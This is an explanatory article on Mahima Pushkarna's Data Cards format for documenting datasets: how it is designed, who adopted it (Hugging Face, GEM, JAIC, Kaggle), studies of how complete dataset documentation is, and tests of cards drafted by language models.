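# Data Cards: how Mahima Pushkarna's dataset documentation has been adopted and received

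## What a Data Card is and what it was meant to achieve

A Data Card is a structured summary of a dataset used to train or test machine-learning models. It describes where the data came from, how people collected and labelled it, and which uses it is and isn't suited to. Mahima Pushkarna, an interaction designer at Google, designed the format with two colleagues, Zaldivar and Kjartansson. They presented it in the paper *Data Cards* in June 2022 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. In November, Google released the Data Cards Playbook, a free set of workshop materials.

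Datasets need documentation because some important information can't be recovered from the data alone. In Klimenko's (2022) interview, *Mahima Pushkarna is making data easier to understand*, Pushkarna gave the example of age. A model trained on a dataset with two or three age buckets will behave very differently from one trained on a dataset with ten. If everyone over 40 is in one bucket, no one can use those labels to check whether the model fails on 80-year-olds. The reasons for choosing those buckets may be recorded only in an old email.

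*Open Images Extended* (Schumann, Ricco and colleagues, 2021) is the Data Card for MIAP (More Inclusive Annotations for People), a Google dataset of 100,000 photographs for fairness research. Paid workers in India drew boxes around the people in each picture and labelled each person's apparent age as young, middle, older or unknown. "Middle" took 51.4% of the boxes, "unknown" 40.2%, "young" 6.3% and "older" 2.0%. Anyone with the files could count those shares, but the card also includes information that the files don't, which is that annotators were told to choose the older of two categories in borderline cases. A researcher comparing a model's errors on "middle" and "older" people would want to know this.

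Others had already proposed ways to document datasets and models. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, a long set of questions and answers covering a dataset from its creation through distribution to maintenance. The same year Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed the data statement, which describes a language dataset's speakers, annotators and context. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, including Zaldivar, proposed the model card in 2019. It is a short report on a trained model's intended use and measured performance, with separate figures for different groups of people. Pushkarna told Klimenko that Data Cards "stand on the shoulders of giants", naming datasheets and model cards.

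Pushkarna and colleagues claimed a way of generating templates as their new contribution. They thought no single template could suit every dataset, but they also wanted readers to be able to compare cards. These aims conflict, and most of the design is an attempt to satisfy both.

### Blocks, themes and scopes

A Data Card is made of blocks, each with a title, a question, room for instructions and a space for the answer. An answer can be a ticked box, a number, a table, a chart or a few paragraphs. Related blocks sit side by side in a row, and rows are stacked into sections. Detail increases across each row, from left to right in English, so a hurried reader can read down the left-hand side while a specialist reads across. Finished cards usually include the titles and answers but not the questions.

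While helping teams write cards, Pushkarna and colleagues identified 31 themes that they thought broad enough to describe any dataset, though not every theme applies to every one. Some are clerical, such as the publisher, funding, version and access rules. Others cover how the team collected and cleaned the data, who labelled them, and how the team settled disagreements between labellers. A third group requires judgement, such as the reasons for creating the dataset, the risks of using it, its known biases, and attributes that the team collected and then left out. The blank template takes up 30 pages of the paper's appendix, while the finished MIAP card is five pages long.

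Each theme becomes a set of questions at three levels of detail, which the designers call scopes. They illustrate this with sensitive human attributes, such as race, gender, age or disability.

A telescope is an overview question that applies to almost any dataset. In this case, the question is whether the dataset contains sensitive human attributes and, if so, which ones from a list. The answers also serve as tags for searching a large collection of cards, and a producer who answers "no" may be able to skip the follow-up questions.

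A periscope is a question about the particular dataset, such as whether the team deliberately collected each attribute on the list or whether others could infer it from the data. The answers tend to be short descriptions, figures or tables, and software can often produce them.

A microscope is a question about reasoning that left no visible trace, such as why the team included certain attributes and how that might affect the use of the dataset. Software is little help in answering it, because only the people who made the decision know the answer.

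At the telescope level, the MIAP card lists only age and gender. One level down, Schumann and colleagues state that they gathered both intentionally and give the percentages for each group. In the longer explanations at the microscope level, they warn that the labels record a stranger's impression and not a person's true age, but argue that the labels are still worth having because researchers can use them to check whether a model works equally well across age ranges.

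Google Research's *Optics*, a slide deck from the Playbook, explains why a card needs all three levels. A card with only telescopes would cover just the obvious. One with only periscopes would be technical without explaining why the details mattered, and one with only microscopes would overwhelm the reader with detail. Pushkarna and colleagues acknowledge that telescopes are the easiest questions to answer but relatively low in value, while microscopes are the hardest to answer. A producer short of time could therefore answer only the telescopes and leave the card inadequate.

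### Finding the questions and grading the answers

Scopes help a team phrase questions once it has a theme. To find themes it might have missed, the designers offer a checklist of stages in a dataset's life called OFTEn, for origins, factuals, transformations, experience and "n=1", meaning a single example. The team takes a topic and asks who, what, when, where, why and how at each stage. The paper does this for consent, and a shortened version gives the idea:

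- **Origins** (planning): who set the terms of consent, and when do they expire?
- **Factuals** (the data as collected): how many data points came with consent, and what happened when someone withdrew it?
- **Transformations** (cleaning, filtering, labelling): which changes to the data do the terms permit?
- **Experience** (the dataset in use): who may use the data, for what, and when must the team ask for consent again?
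- **n=1**: what does the consent form look like?

Teams can also use the same grid to check an existing template. In Google Research's *OFTEn Lens Brainstorm*, the Playbook exercise built on the grid, they sort their questions by stage and look for gaps. Experience with a dataset, the fourth stage, accumulates after release, so a card that covers it properly needs continual updates.

The designers also needed a way to tell a good card from a poor one. At first they gave each new card two reviewers who did not know the dataset, but the comments that came back were often too speculative for producers to act on. So they collected 98 concepts that experts at Google used to judge datasets and their documentation, set aside 21 about usability and user experience, and sorted the rest into 20 clusters and finally five "dimensions":

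- **Accountability:** do the producers show ownership, reflection and systematic decision-making?
- **Utility:** can readers work out whether the dataset suits their task?
- **Quality:** does the card convey how rigorous and complete the dataset is, in terms that many readers can follow?
- **Impact:** does it set expectations about the good and bad consequences of use?
- **Risk and recommendations:** does it make known risks clear, with enough information and alternatives for a sensible trade-off?

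Reviewers grade each dimension from "poor" to "outstanding", cite their evidence and suggest a next step. According to Pushkarna and colleagues, reviewers found it easier to give usable feedback this way, and several felt more confident in their assessments. The authors do not report whether two reviewers would give the same card the same grade.

The first dimension, "accountability", describes a quality of a document. In debates about governance, the word usually means that identifiable people must answer for decisions about a system and can face consequences for them. A card could therefore be rated "outstanding" on this dimension even if nobody faces consequences for a bad decision.

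### How Google developed it

The work took 24 months. Pushkarna and colleagues worked with 12 Google teams of four to more than 20 people to write 22 cards for image, language, tabular, video, audio and relational datasets. (*The Data Cards Playbook* (Pushkarna and Zaldivar, 2022) mentions fifteen teams that used their templates.) A focus group of nine outsiders, from fields including law, policy and academia, annotated printed drafts. Then 191 employees took a MaxDiff survey, picking the most and least important items from short lists, to show how much each of the 31 themes mattered to them. Pushkarna and colleagues used the ranking to revise the design but did not include it in the paper.

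The designers also ran a three-day study with 30 experts from sixteen teams who made, used or reviewed datasets. The experts could not name any exemplary documentation, though they could name plenty of bad examples. This persuaded the designers that they needed explicit criteria.

Participants in these studies complained that documents meant to provide transparency were opaque, because their writers assumed too much of the reader. Producers, who make and document a dataset, tended to picture readers much like themselves, but few of the actual readers were. Pushkarna and colleagues call those readers agents: people who read a card to decide, or help others decide, how to use the data. Agents include ethics reviewers who will never open the files, but not members of the public who use the resulting product, for whom Pushkarna and colleagues recommend a different kind of document.

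Participants also said that known gaps mattered as much to their decisions as known facts. A blank field could mean that the information is secret, does not apply or is unknown, and a good card makes clear which.

Nearly all this evidence comes from inside one very large company, where a team writing its first card could ask the format's designers for help. A university laboratory or a volunteer uploading a dataset doesn't have that help. The authors call for studies with a wider range of people across several industries.

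Google published its first Data Card in 2020, two years before the paper came out. It documented the Crowdsourced Extension of Google's *Open Images Extended*, a set of photographs that users of a Google phone app had contributed, most of them from India. The MIAP card followed in 2021. Google wrote that year that its internal reviewers had required the card because of the risks of labelling people by perceived gender and age, but according to the 2022 paper, the reviewers only recommended it.

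### The Playbook

The workshop method also predates the paper. *Data Cards Playbook* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Nanas, 2021) gives the method's publication date as 5 March 2021, and the team held a workshop on it at FAccT that year. The team fully launched it on 17 November 2022, with 33 activities in four modules.

In the first module, Ask, a team decides what it means by transparency, identifies its readers and works with them to assemble a template. In Inspect, the team tests the template, for instance by trying it on real datasets or sorting its questions into those that software can answer and those that need a person. No one fills in a card until the third module, Answer, which includes exercises such as a fishbone diagram for tracing how use of the dataset could lead to harm. In Audit, the team checks the completed card before publication, using tools such as a grading sheet for the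 five dimensions.

Google Research's *Activities*, the catalogue on the project's website, lists 30 Playbook exercises. Of these, 19 belong to the Ask and Inspect modules, which are about designing a template rather than completing one.

Pushkarna and Zaldivar said Data Cards were not a comprehensive solution for fairness, accountability or transparency. In an undated notice on the project's home page, *The Data Cards Playbook*, Google Research now describes the 2022 version as "one historical example" of an approach to documentation, which may not reflect current approaches.

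### From a card to a consequence

Pushkarna told Klimenko that she wanted Data Cards to become "a cultural mainstay", something practitioners would hardly notice but would miss if it were gone. She wanted finding out why someone made a dataset to be as easy as looking up a film's rating.

Reaching that goal takes several steps, and each can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. Organisations have to adopt the cards, and producers have to fill them in well, including the hard questions about reasons. Agents then have to read them, and what they read has to change some decisions, leading a team to drop a dataset, for example, or rule out a use. For cards to deliver accountability in the stronger sense, someone must also be answerable for those decisions. The 2022 paper offers two case studies in support, and Pushkarna and colleagues describe their evidence as "qualitative and anecdotal". They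 wrote that measuring the cards' true value would have to wait for broad and deep adoption across the industry.

Adopting Data Cards can mean three different things. An organisation adopts the name when it calls its documentation a "data card", whatever the document contains. It adopts the template when it reuses Google's sections, questions or layout. It adopts the method when it works out with its own readers what they need to know, builds a template from that and tests it. Use of the name is easy to count but proves little. It is much harder to tell from outside whether a team has used the method, because following it faithfully may produce a template that looks nothing like Google's.

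## Who uses Data Cards and what other templates took from them

Teams at Google wrote 22 Data Cards with the format's designers, but Pushkarna and colleagues cite only three public ones in their 2022 paper. Two are the Open Images cards of 2020 and 2021. The third, written in 2021 by Anja Austermann and three colleagues, covers a set of Wikipedia biographies for testing translation software. The designers noticed more people at Google writing cards voluntarily after seeing finished ones, but they give no figures. Some readers of the MIAP card also asked for templates of their own.

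Google staff who adopted Data Cards tended to start from a colleague's finished card for a similar dataset instead of the template. They deleted and reworded questions, so the cards became less alike over time. Pushkarna and colleagues concluded that the format's success depends partly on the organisation using it, including its minimum requirements, incentives and training.

Some of that training is public. Google's *Module 3*, an online lesson on answering a card's questions, teaches a way of working more than a set of headings. Before writing anything, writers plan around a reader by filling in a table with the reader's decision, what the reader wants from the card, the content that would meet that need and how technical it should be. In one example, a software engineer deciding whether to test a working product's model on the dataset needs to know the dataset's intended and unsuitable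 uses, and how earlier models performed on it.

The designers had also tried their workshop method before the paper came out, with teams working in areas including healthcare data, geospatial machine learning, community research and large language models. Most teams already felt that transparency was good, but they had to agree on what it meant and who their readers were before they could decide what a card should contain. This is the widest reported use of the method, although Pushkarna and colleagues name none of the teams and describe the results only in general terms.

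Google did not build Data Cards into the contributor instructions for TensorFlow Datasets, its library of ready-to-use datasets. TensorFlow's guide, *Writing custom datasets*, has no Data Card template or link to one. Contributors run a command that creates a folder of files to complete, including a README for a free-form description, a citation file and a list of approved tags, from which they delete those that don't apply. Under the guide, anyone who skips corrupted examples should note how many they dropped and why, a request that would suit a microscope question. TensorFlow lists Open Images V4 among its datasets, but neither of the two extensions that have Data Cards.

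The Playbook's repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site, gives a rough idea of outside interest. In July 2025 ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, recorded 187 stars, which work like bookmarks, and 48 copies made by other users. It dated the latest upload to 31 May 2024. RepositoryStats' *PAIR-code / datacardsplaybook*, a slightly earlier snapshot, listed 177 stars and 70 commits (recorded changes), the last made two years before. The two dates could both be right, because an upload can go to a side version of a project without changing the main one. On the repository's front page, Pushkarna and colleagues still describe the Playbook as "being actively developed", under an FAQ heading marked "Coming Soon".

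These numbers suggest modest interest and little recent maintenance, but they are a poor measure of use. The template is a Word document that a team can download and fill in without starring or copying the repository.

### Other documents called data cards

Kaggle, a data-science platform that Google owns, also has data cards. According to Alvarado Rojas (2025), in *Hollow Datasets*, they hold basic metadata such as a dataset's title, description, tags and column names. The dates don't suggest that Kaggle took the idea from Pushkarna's team. In May 2019, Kaggle introduced its Usability Rating, which scores datasets from 0 to 10 using parts of the card, and Google published its first Data Card the following year. Kaggle could have borrowed the label later, but Alvarado Rojas gives no origin for the label and does not cite Pushkarna.

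The rating also differs from the grading method of Google's designers, which uses human reviewers who can mark down a fully completed card if its answers are unhelpful. Kaggle calculates its score with an algorithm that is only partly public. To study it, Alvarado Rojas prepared a dataset on the platform, read users' discussions of the rating and traced the features used to calculate it.

Alvarado Rojas argues that the rating turns quality into a measure of documentation effort. A dataset can earn a good score even if its card omits the context needed to judge the data. Alvarado Rojas calls such a dataset a "hollow dataset". This is an interpretation of how the platform works, and Alvarado Rojas leaves the views of the rating's developers and users to later research. The same risk applies to any organisation that adopts cards and then wants to track them with a single number.

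The US Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) is the best-known outside adopter listed by Pushkarna and colleagues. In September 2021, JAIC announced in *Enabling AI with Data Cards* that it had "recently adopted the industry-proven use of data cards" and begun developing a workflow for them. Staff hoped the cards would give defence teams a catalogue of datasets to browse and make it easier to reproduce earlier work.

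JAIC credits "industry" in general and names neither Google nor Pushkarna. It says a data card contains dataset summaries and labelling methods, as Google would, but adds the performance and biases of the model, which belong in a model card. The only files it describes its data scientists producing are "model card data". The announcement is good evidence that the Pentagon was using the name "data card" by 2021. JAIC calls its cards "internally customized" and shows none of their questions, so there is only weak evidence that it used Google's template.

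Commercial suppliers use the term too. Datatonic describes software components that can update data cards and model cards automatically when a model or its training data changes. This would be useful because a card can go out of date as soon as someone edits the dataset. But Pushkarna and colleagues found that readers strongly opposed automating some fields, especially those containing assumptions or reasons.

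### Where Hugging Face's template came from

Hugging Face hosts a very large collection of public models and datasets, so if its dataset cards were based on Data Cards, they would be by far the biggest success for Data Cards. Pushkarna and colleagues come close to suggesting this when they write that, following Google's first card, public and private organisations "sought to adopt similar constructs", citing Hugging Face, JAIC and a text-generation benchmark called GEM.

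McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues (2021), who built the Hugging Face template, give a different history in *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models*. They say they started from Bender and Friedman's data statements and Mitchell and colleagues' model cards, and they cite the Data Cards Playbook once, in a survey of related work. Hugging Face's *Create a dataset card*, a guide for people uploading data, also traces the idea of dataset cards to model cards.

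McMillan-Major and colleagues' account of the design supports this. Their first draft of the template had eight sections, on topics including the tasks a dataset supported, its languages, its creators, its known limitations and its licence. They used the draft to write a card for SNLI, a well-known language dataset, and asked SNLI's curators and the Hugging Face team for comments. They then reorganised the template under five headings: description, structure, creation, considerations for use, and additional information.

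The "creation" section covers the reasons for choosing the data, then who produced the original language and who annotated it, as a data statement does. The revision also added a section on personal information and a prompt about the dataset's possible social effects, good and bad.

The Hugging Face template and Data Cards share many topics, but this is weak evidence of borrowing, because anyone documenting a dataset would want to cover its origin, labelling and biases. Distinctive features of Data Cards would be better evidence, but the template has none of them. It doesn't divide questions into scopes, arrange answers in columns of increasing detail, or include an equivalent of the five dimensions.

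The two groups also expected different people to write the cards. A Data Card relies on the dataset's producers, who can explain their own decisions. At Hugging Face, the person adding a dataset to the library is often someone else and may not know the answers. McMillan-Major and colleagues therefore filled the blank sections with "More Information Needed" and hosted the cards on GitHub, where other people could complete or correct them. This makes it easy to publish a mostly empty card, but it also lets users who discover a flaw years later document it.

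Pushkarna and colleagues wrote for agents rather than the public. McMillan-Major and colleagues gave high priority to "indirect stakeholders", such as the people whose language appears in a dataset, and revised their template so that these readers could follow it more easily.

The makers' account is more convincing. Google's card came first, but there is no sign that Hugging Face copied it, and the phrase "similar constructs" only describes a resemblance. That resemblance most likely comes from model cards, which both groups drew on. Some informal influence is still possible, because Sebastian Gehrmann, a Google researcher, co-wrote the paper on the Hugging Face template, and Pushkarna and colleagues thank him for his contributions to the Playbook.

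### GEM's two templates

GEM (Generation, Evaluation and Metrics) is a benchmark for systems that generate text, such as summaries or simplified articles. It is the clearest example of an outside project using the Playbook's method, because its organisers wrote a template without the Playbook and then used the Playbook to revise it.

None of the benchmark's original datasets had a card. McMillan-Major and colleagues adapted the Hugging Face template, tried it on two datasets and revised it based on feedback. Text-generation datasets often contain language in both the input and the desired output, so writers had to explain where each came from. The new template also included questions about what the generated text was supposed to communicate, why the dataset was in the benchmark and what the organisers had changed.

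Another added question covers effects on underserved communities. McMillan-Major and colleagues give the example of a language with few digital resources, whose only dataset records university students taking part in an experiment. A model trained on it would miss how older people speak, but people might still treat it as a model of the whole language because they have no alternative.

Writers completed this first template in a text file while consulting a separate guide, and the organisers found that they needed more help. For the second version of the benchmark, Gehrmann, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *GEMv2*, assessed both the template and the finished cards against the Playbook's five dimensions. They identified six improvements:

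| Dimension | What the organisers wanted to improve |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Make clear who updates a card when the dataset changes, turns out to have limitations or goes out of use |
| Utility | Show the recommended way of evaluating a model on the dataset prominently |
| Quality | Set up a process for checking that cards are complete and good enough |
| Impact | Make clear that the organisers are curators and not editors, and that criticism in a card concerns the data and not its creators |
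| Risk and recommendations | Ask more about personal information in the data |
| Risk and recommendations | Explain how the dataset differs from others with a similar purpose, so that readers can choose between them |

Most of these would be hard to find by comparing GEM's headings with Google's. The first template already had headings for the dataset's curators and for personal information. The dimensions drew attention to whether the cards worked as intended, for example whether anyone would still be maintaining them in three years.

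Gehrmann and colleagues also divided the questions into telescopes, periscopes and microscopes. The GEM web page displays the three groups in columns, with the overview on the left, much as a Data Card does. But GEM simplified the idea behind the groups by sorting questions by the length of the expected answer, whereas Pushkarna and colleagues had sorted them by the kind of knowledge required. The two methods usually give the same result, because reasons take longer to write down than facts. The results can differ, however, since a long table of file contents is still technical detail, and a team might explain an important decision in one sentence.

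GEM automated more of its template than Google did. Pushkarna and colleagues had built theirs in Google Docs, which kept them from adding the automation that producers often requested. Gehrmann and colleagues built an online form with instructions beside each field and progress bars for each section. The form shows some questions only when an earlier answer makes them relevant, so a writer who reports a risk of personal information, for instance, then has to say what kind. It saves the answers in a structured file, which software turns into both a README and a web page.

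The new version covered 40 datasets in 51 languages, up from 13 datasets in the first. The organisers produced the cards and data-loading code during a month-long hackathon to which they invited the datasets' original authors. They attribute the growth to several changes, including simpler ways of adding data and running evaluations, so it is unclear how much the cards contributed.

Structured answers let the organisers make comparisons between cards that free text would not have allowed. Writers marked personal information as unlikely or definitely absent in twenty cards, and as likely or definitely present in ten. In two of the cards reporting none, the writers explained that the data came from public-domain sources such as Wikipedia. Yet several of the other ten datasets also used only public-domain data. Gehrmann and colleagues suspected that writers were confused about what counts as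 personal information. Pushkarna and colleagues wanted readers to be able to compare cards, but here asking the same question in the same format wasn't enough to make the answers comparable.

Pushkarna and Vivian Tsai, who both worked on the Playbook, co-authored the *GEMv2* paper, and Gehrmann led the project from Google Research, so GEM is not an independent test of the Playbook. The team could get advice from the Playbook's designers that someone with only the website could not. The revision also started from an existing template and its completed cards, while the Playbook's first module has a team start from its readers. GEM does show that a team can use the dimensions and scopes to improve a template developed elsewhere without having to adopt Google's questions.

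### Cards that software can read

Pushkarna and colleagues thought that industry-wide adoption might require agreed standards for what cards contain and for moving information between systems. Hugging Face has since standardized part of its dataset documentation. In its current guide, *Dataset Cards*, a dataset card is a README with an optional block of metadata at the top. The block has fields such as language, licence and task, which visitors can use to filter their searches.

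Telescope questions were meant to do the same job in a large collection of Data Cards. Hugging Face's guide doesn't mention Data Cards, however, and its advice on the written part is much looser than Google's. Hugging Face suggests including information about potential biases and points to an existing card as a model.

Dataset owners can also use the guide to mark their data as compatible with mlcroissant, a software library for Croissant, a shared format for machine-readable metadata. Such formats suit facts that fit in a fixed field, such as a licence or a file type. The reasons that microscope questions in Data Cards are meant to capture are harder to standardise, because it is easier for software to check that an explanation is present than that it is informative.

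Researchers have started to impose structure on existing cards as well. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) describes a collection built from Hugging Face models and datasets that have an associated scientific paper. The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to rewrite the free-form descriptions as structured files, following categories they devised. The collection, gathered in August 2025, contains 123,013 model cards and 6,481 of what the researchers call "data cards".

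Those 6,481 documents began as Hugging Face descriptions, which the researchers reorganised under their own categories. Anyone measuring the influence of Pushkarna's work by searching for "data cards" would count them all. Citations are a better guide to who knows the work, but they don't show who uses it. For example, *TEDI* (2025), a set of indicators for analysing and comparing dataset documentation, cites the Data Cards paper, but a researcher can cite a format to compare it with others without ever filling in a card.

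## What studies show about writing and reading dataset cards

Most research on how people document datasets uses Hugging Face cards, because they are public and easy to download in bulk. Google's designers cite only three public Data Cards, too few for statistics, so almost everything known about how people write and read Data Cards comes from those designers. Studies of other formats are only indirect evidence about Data Cards, but they are still useful because anyone filling in a template faces similar difficulties.

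### How much gets filled in

The most detailed count of what dataset cards contain dates from March 2023. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined all 24,065 datasets then on Hugging Face and found that 7,433 of them, or 30.9%, had a card that wasn't empty. They used software to check whether those cards had text under the five headings that Hugging Face suggested. All five sections had text in 86.0% of cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, compared with 7.9% of cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded.

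Even the popular cards were lopsided. Descriptions of the dataset and its structure made up 36.2% and 33.6% of their text. The section on considerations for use, which covers social impact, biases and limitations, made up 2.1%. (Yang and colleagues also write that only about 2% of cards contain this section. That can't be right, because 7.9% of cards had all five sections even among datasets with no downloads.)

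Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) used a stricter test than whether a heading has some text under it. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, first published in 2023, they checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets for about 40 yes-or-no items, mostly taken from datasheets. They took 25 datasets each from Hugging Face, Kaggle and two older repositories, OpenML and UCI. Very few pages had more than half of the items that applied to them. Hugging Face had the highest average, but not by much.

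The gaps were much the same. Of the 100 pages, 95% described tasks people had already used the data for, but only 2% named uses to avoid. None analysed how the dataset might affect the people whose data it contained or included a list of corrections.

Rondina and colleagues also found that people tend to supply the information requested on a platform's form. Every OpenML and UCI page included a licence or terms of use, compared with 48% of Hugging Face pages. Every Kaggle and OpenML page had summary statistics, while no Hugging Face page did. Adding a field to the upload form may therefore improve completeness more than writing a better guide.

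Hugging Face has grown since then, and *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) covers 554,300 of its datasets, about 23 times as many as Yang and colleagues had. Only 12.9% had a task tag and 10.2% had a language tag. These tags are the closest thing on Hugging Face to telescope questions, which are supposed to be easy. The figures overstate the problem somewhat, since some image datasets have no language to report and a writer may mention the language in the text without adding a tag. But datasets without these tags still don't appear when users filter a search by task or language.

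*TEDI* checked the documentation of more than 100 multimodal datasets (those combining, for example, images and text) against 143 questions and concluded that many datasets in common research use don't meet minimum ethical standards. Because the study relied on documentation, the creators of some datasets may have followed better practices than they wrote down.

The other recent counts are of model cards. Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, found that 753,881 of the 2.3 million models on Hugging Face in December 2025 had no README. They also compared the headings in small samples of cards with the "zero draft", a proposed documentation standard from a consortium run by NIST, the US standards agency. On the more lenient of two measures, 56% of the cards for 39 very popular models and 35% of those for 92 more typical models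 had at least one heading that partly matched a heading in the draft's template for training data.

Two other studies had similar results. In *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), researchers read 100 Hugging Face model cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but only about 60% mentioned uses outside the model's scope. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), researchers used Hugging Face repositories to generate machine-readable inventories of what goes into a model. The average completeness score across 97,940 records was 54 out of 100.

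Across these studies, writers usually describe what they built but often leave out its limits. In Data Card terms, they answer telescope and periscope questions about the contents more often than microscope questions about reasons and consequences, although the figures on tags show that they skip easy questions too.

### Whether the answers are any good

Yang and colleagues also had five people rate 150 randomly chosen dataset cards on a scale up to 5. The cards averaged 2.92 for describing the dataset, 1.21 for explaining how its makers had processed the data, and 1.14 for guidance on using it. Raters tended to give higher overall scores to cards they considered comprehensive, and they tended to consider longer cards more comprehensive. They didn't check the cards against the data, so the ratings don't show that longer cards were more accurate. The researchers call this part of their work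 preliminary.

Evidence on accuracy in Data Cards comes from Google, where Pushkarna and colleagues watched more than 18 producers at work and interviewed ten to check their observations. Copying finished cards saved producers time but led to more inaccurate answers and spread errors from one card to others. If someone had deleted a relevant question from the copied card, the next producer had no way of knowing it had been there.

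Producers also wrote "N/A" when they were unsure of an answer. This defeats one of the format's main aims, letting readers tell an unknown fact from one that doesn't apply. It also makes completion rates less meaningful, since a count of filled fields could include "N/A". Teams that wrote several cards got better at expressing uncertainty precisely. Pushkarna and colleagues don't say how many of the ten interviewees did any of these things, or how many errors they found.

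*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) argues that the formats are part of the problem. Datasheets ask open-ended questions but provide no standard for judging the answers, and conference checklists often accept a bare "yes", "no" or "N/A". The paper proposes DataRubrics, a set of ten criteria covering areas such as data sources, annotators and quality checks. An assessor chooses from defined labels, gives a reason and cites the supporting passage.

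This criticism applies less to Data Cards, which have had a grading scheme with five dimensions since 2022. Winata and colleagues compare their rubric, DataRubrics, with datasheets, data statements and two other schemes, but not with Google's five dimensions. Both require assessors to cite evidence. DataRubrics has more specific labels and is meant for both human and automated assessors.

A rubric doesn't prevent misreading, however. Winata and colleagues had experts apply theirs to 100 papers submitted to the datasets track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and had a second expert check each result. They then rechecked 100 of the experts' annotations with help from a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, and found that 26% were still wrong. Many of the errors came from mistaking human labeling of a dataset for machine labeling, and the automated assessments contained similar mistakes.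 The experts were reading full papers, not cards, so the error rate may not carry over, but a hurried reader of a card could probably also misunderstand how a dataset was labeled.

### Cards drafted by language models

Language models could fill in many of the missing fields cheaply. Published tests suggest they are better at stating facts than at explaining reasons, but most of these tests used model cards rather than dataset cards, and none used the leading language models of late 2026.

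*Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that takes each question in a template, finds relevant passages in a project's paper and code repository, and has a language model write the answer. Human evaluators compared cards written by seven language models with human-written cards for a sample of 50 models. The human-written cards came from a set that Hugging Face staff had rewritten and that the researchers considered the best available.

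The human cards scored slightly higher on accuracy than those of the best language model, Claude 3 Opus (6.66 against 6.56), but much lower on completeness (1.92 against 7.28). The eight scores on each measure add up to 36, as average ranks from 1 to 8 would, so they seem to show which cards evaluators preferred rather than how many statements were wrong.

An automated test in the same study gives something closer to an error rate. GPT-4 judged how well the retrieved passages supported each answer. Claude 3 Opus scored 85 out of 100 when summarising a model's results, but 71 when describing its biases, risks and limitations. GPT-4's own answers scored 86 and 64 respectively. An unsupported statement may still be true, but a reader could not check it against the source.

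Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, tested how well language models write dataset cards whose categories were partly based on those of Pushkarna and colleagues. They gave ten models, mostly small or inexpensive ones, a research paper and asked for a card. They compared the results with reference cards that a group of language models, including two of the ten, had compiled from the paper, the code repository and the Hugging Face page. Two human experts rated a sample of the reference cards.

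For datasets, the ten models filled 28% to 70% of the fields that were filled in the reference cards. A panel of three language models rated the quality of their answers from 3.06 to 4.30 out of 5. All ten scored lower on dataset cards than on model cards, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to research papers treating datasets as secondary. Across both kinds of card, completeness was above 70% for explicit facts such as model details but below 50% for ethical considerations and maintenance. The top scorer, a version of Qwen3, had also selected the evidence for the reference cards, which may have given it an advantage.

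*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) has a similar result for model cards. Sections such as citations and training data scored 0.88 to 0.92 for similarity to the reference text, while sections that needed interpretation scored roughly 0.76 to 0.80. Similarity is a weak test of accuracy, since one wrong number can make a sentence false while leaving it almost identical to the reference.

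Better models might close only part of this gap. Zhang and colleagues found that fields with little information in the reference cards were harder to complete, which suggests that the sources lack the necessary detail. But when they gave the top-scoring model all the sources behind the reference cards, its scores barely improved, which they attributed to its poor handling of long documents. A stronger model could handle long documents better, but it couldn't recover reasons that nobody wrote down, such as why the age buckets in Pushkarna's example were chosen.

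The test results mostly support Pushkarna and colleagues' view that software should fill in statistics and charts, while people explain assumptions and decisions.

But people often don't write those explanations. Liu and colleagues searched 2,495 human-written model cards and found that only 31% mentioned limitations or weaknesses and 15% mentioned bias. Without a machine-written draft, a volunteer uploading a dataset may leave the limitations section empty. Readers can at least see from an empty section that nobody has addressed the question, whereas a fluent draft can hide that. Zhang and colleagues say that people should review generated cards and treat them as preliminary drafts. A useful review would have to include someone who made the dataset, since an outsider could check the draft only against the same incomplete sources.

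### Whether cards change decisions

Pushkarna and colleagues describe two cases at Google in which writing a Data Card had an effect. Both accounts come from the people who designed Data Cards, and neither case had a comparison group.

The MIAP dataset of people in photographs was already finished when internal ethics reviewers recommended a card. Its creators knew it well, but their analyses were scattered across several documents, so they spent a few days compiling the analyses. Their draft card noted that nearly 40% of the age labels were "unknown".

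The reviewers couldn't tell whether the high rate of "unknown" labels was acceptable, and they asked how annotators had decided to use the label. Such rates turned out to be fairly typical for this kind of data. The team attributed them to the size of the boxes drawn around people, 30% of which covered less than 1% of the image. The creators added a section on box sizes, made more charts and worked out new fields for future image datasets. After release, some users of the dataset said they found the card useful, though the creators had no direct access to its users.

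The card helped reviewers notice a puzzling number and get an explanation, which later readers could also see. But the account includes no mention of changes to the labels or of anyone deciding against using the dataset because of the card.

In the other case, the card did affect the data. A team of software engineers and a product manager had noticed that some models relied on names to classify a person's perceived gender. Earlier training data had too few names that were from outside America or uncommon in English. The team set out to build a more geographically varied test set from Wikipedia biographies, and soon realised that it would also have to consider race, age, gender, background and profession. It could use countries as a rough measure of geography, but it would have to infer gender from the text. The team worried that model developers would misuse the dataset if they didn't know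 its purpose or its definition of gender.

Writing the card took about 20 hours and made the team consider how they had selected and reviewed the data, what they had assumed and what they didn't know. Experts who joined the discussions pointed out that gender was hard to establish from the biographies. The team then agreed to define perceived gender by the gendered terms in the text, labeling biographies "masculine" or "feminine", or "neutral" if they described groups. The finished card explains why the dataset leaves out non-binary people and why the team excluded some of the data they had collected.

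Rethinking these decisions added more time to the project than writing the card did. The team realised that some of the discussions about the card were really about the dataset and would have been more useful at the design stage. In both cases, leaving the card until the end made it feel like more work. Pushkarna and colleagues therefore recommend writing a card while creating the dataset.

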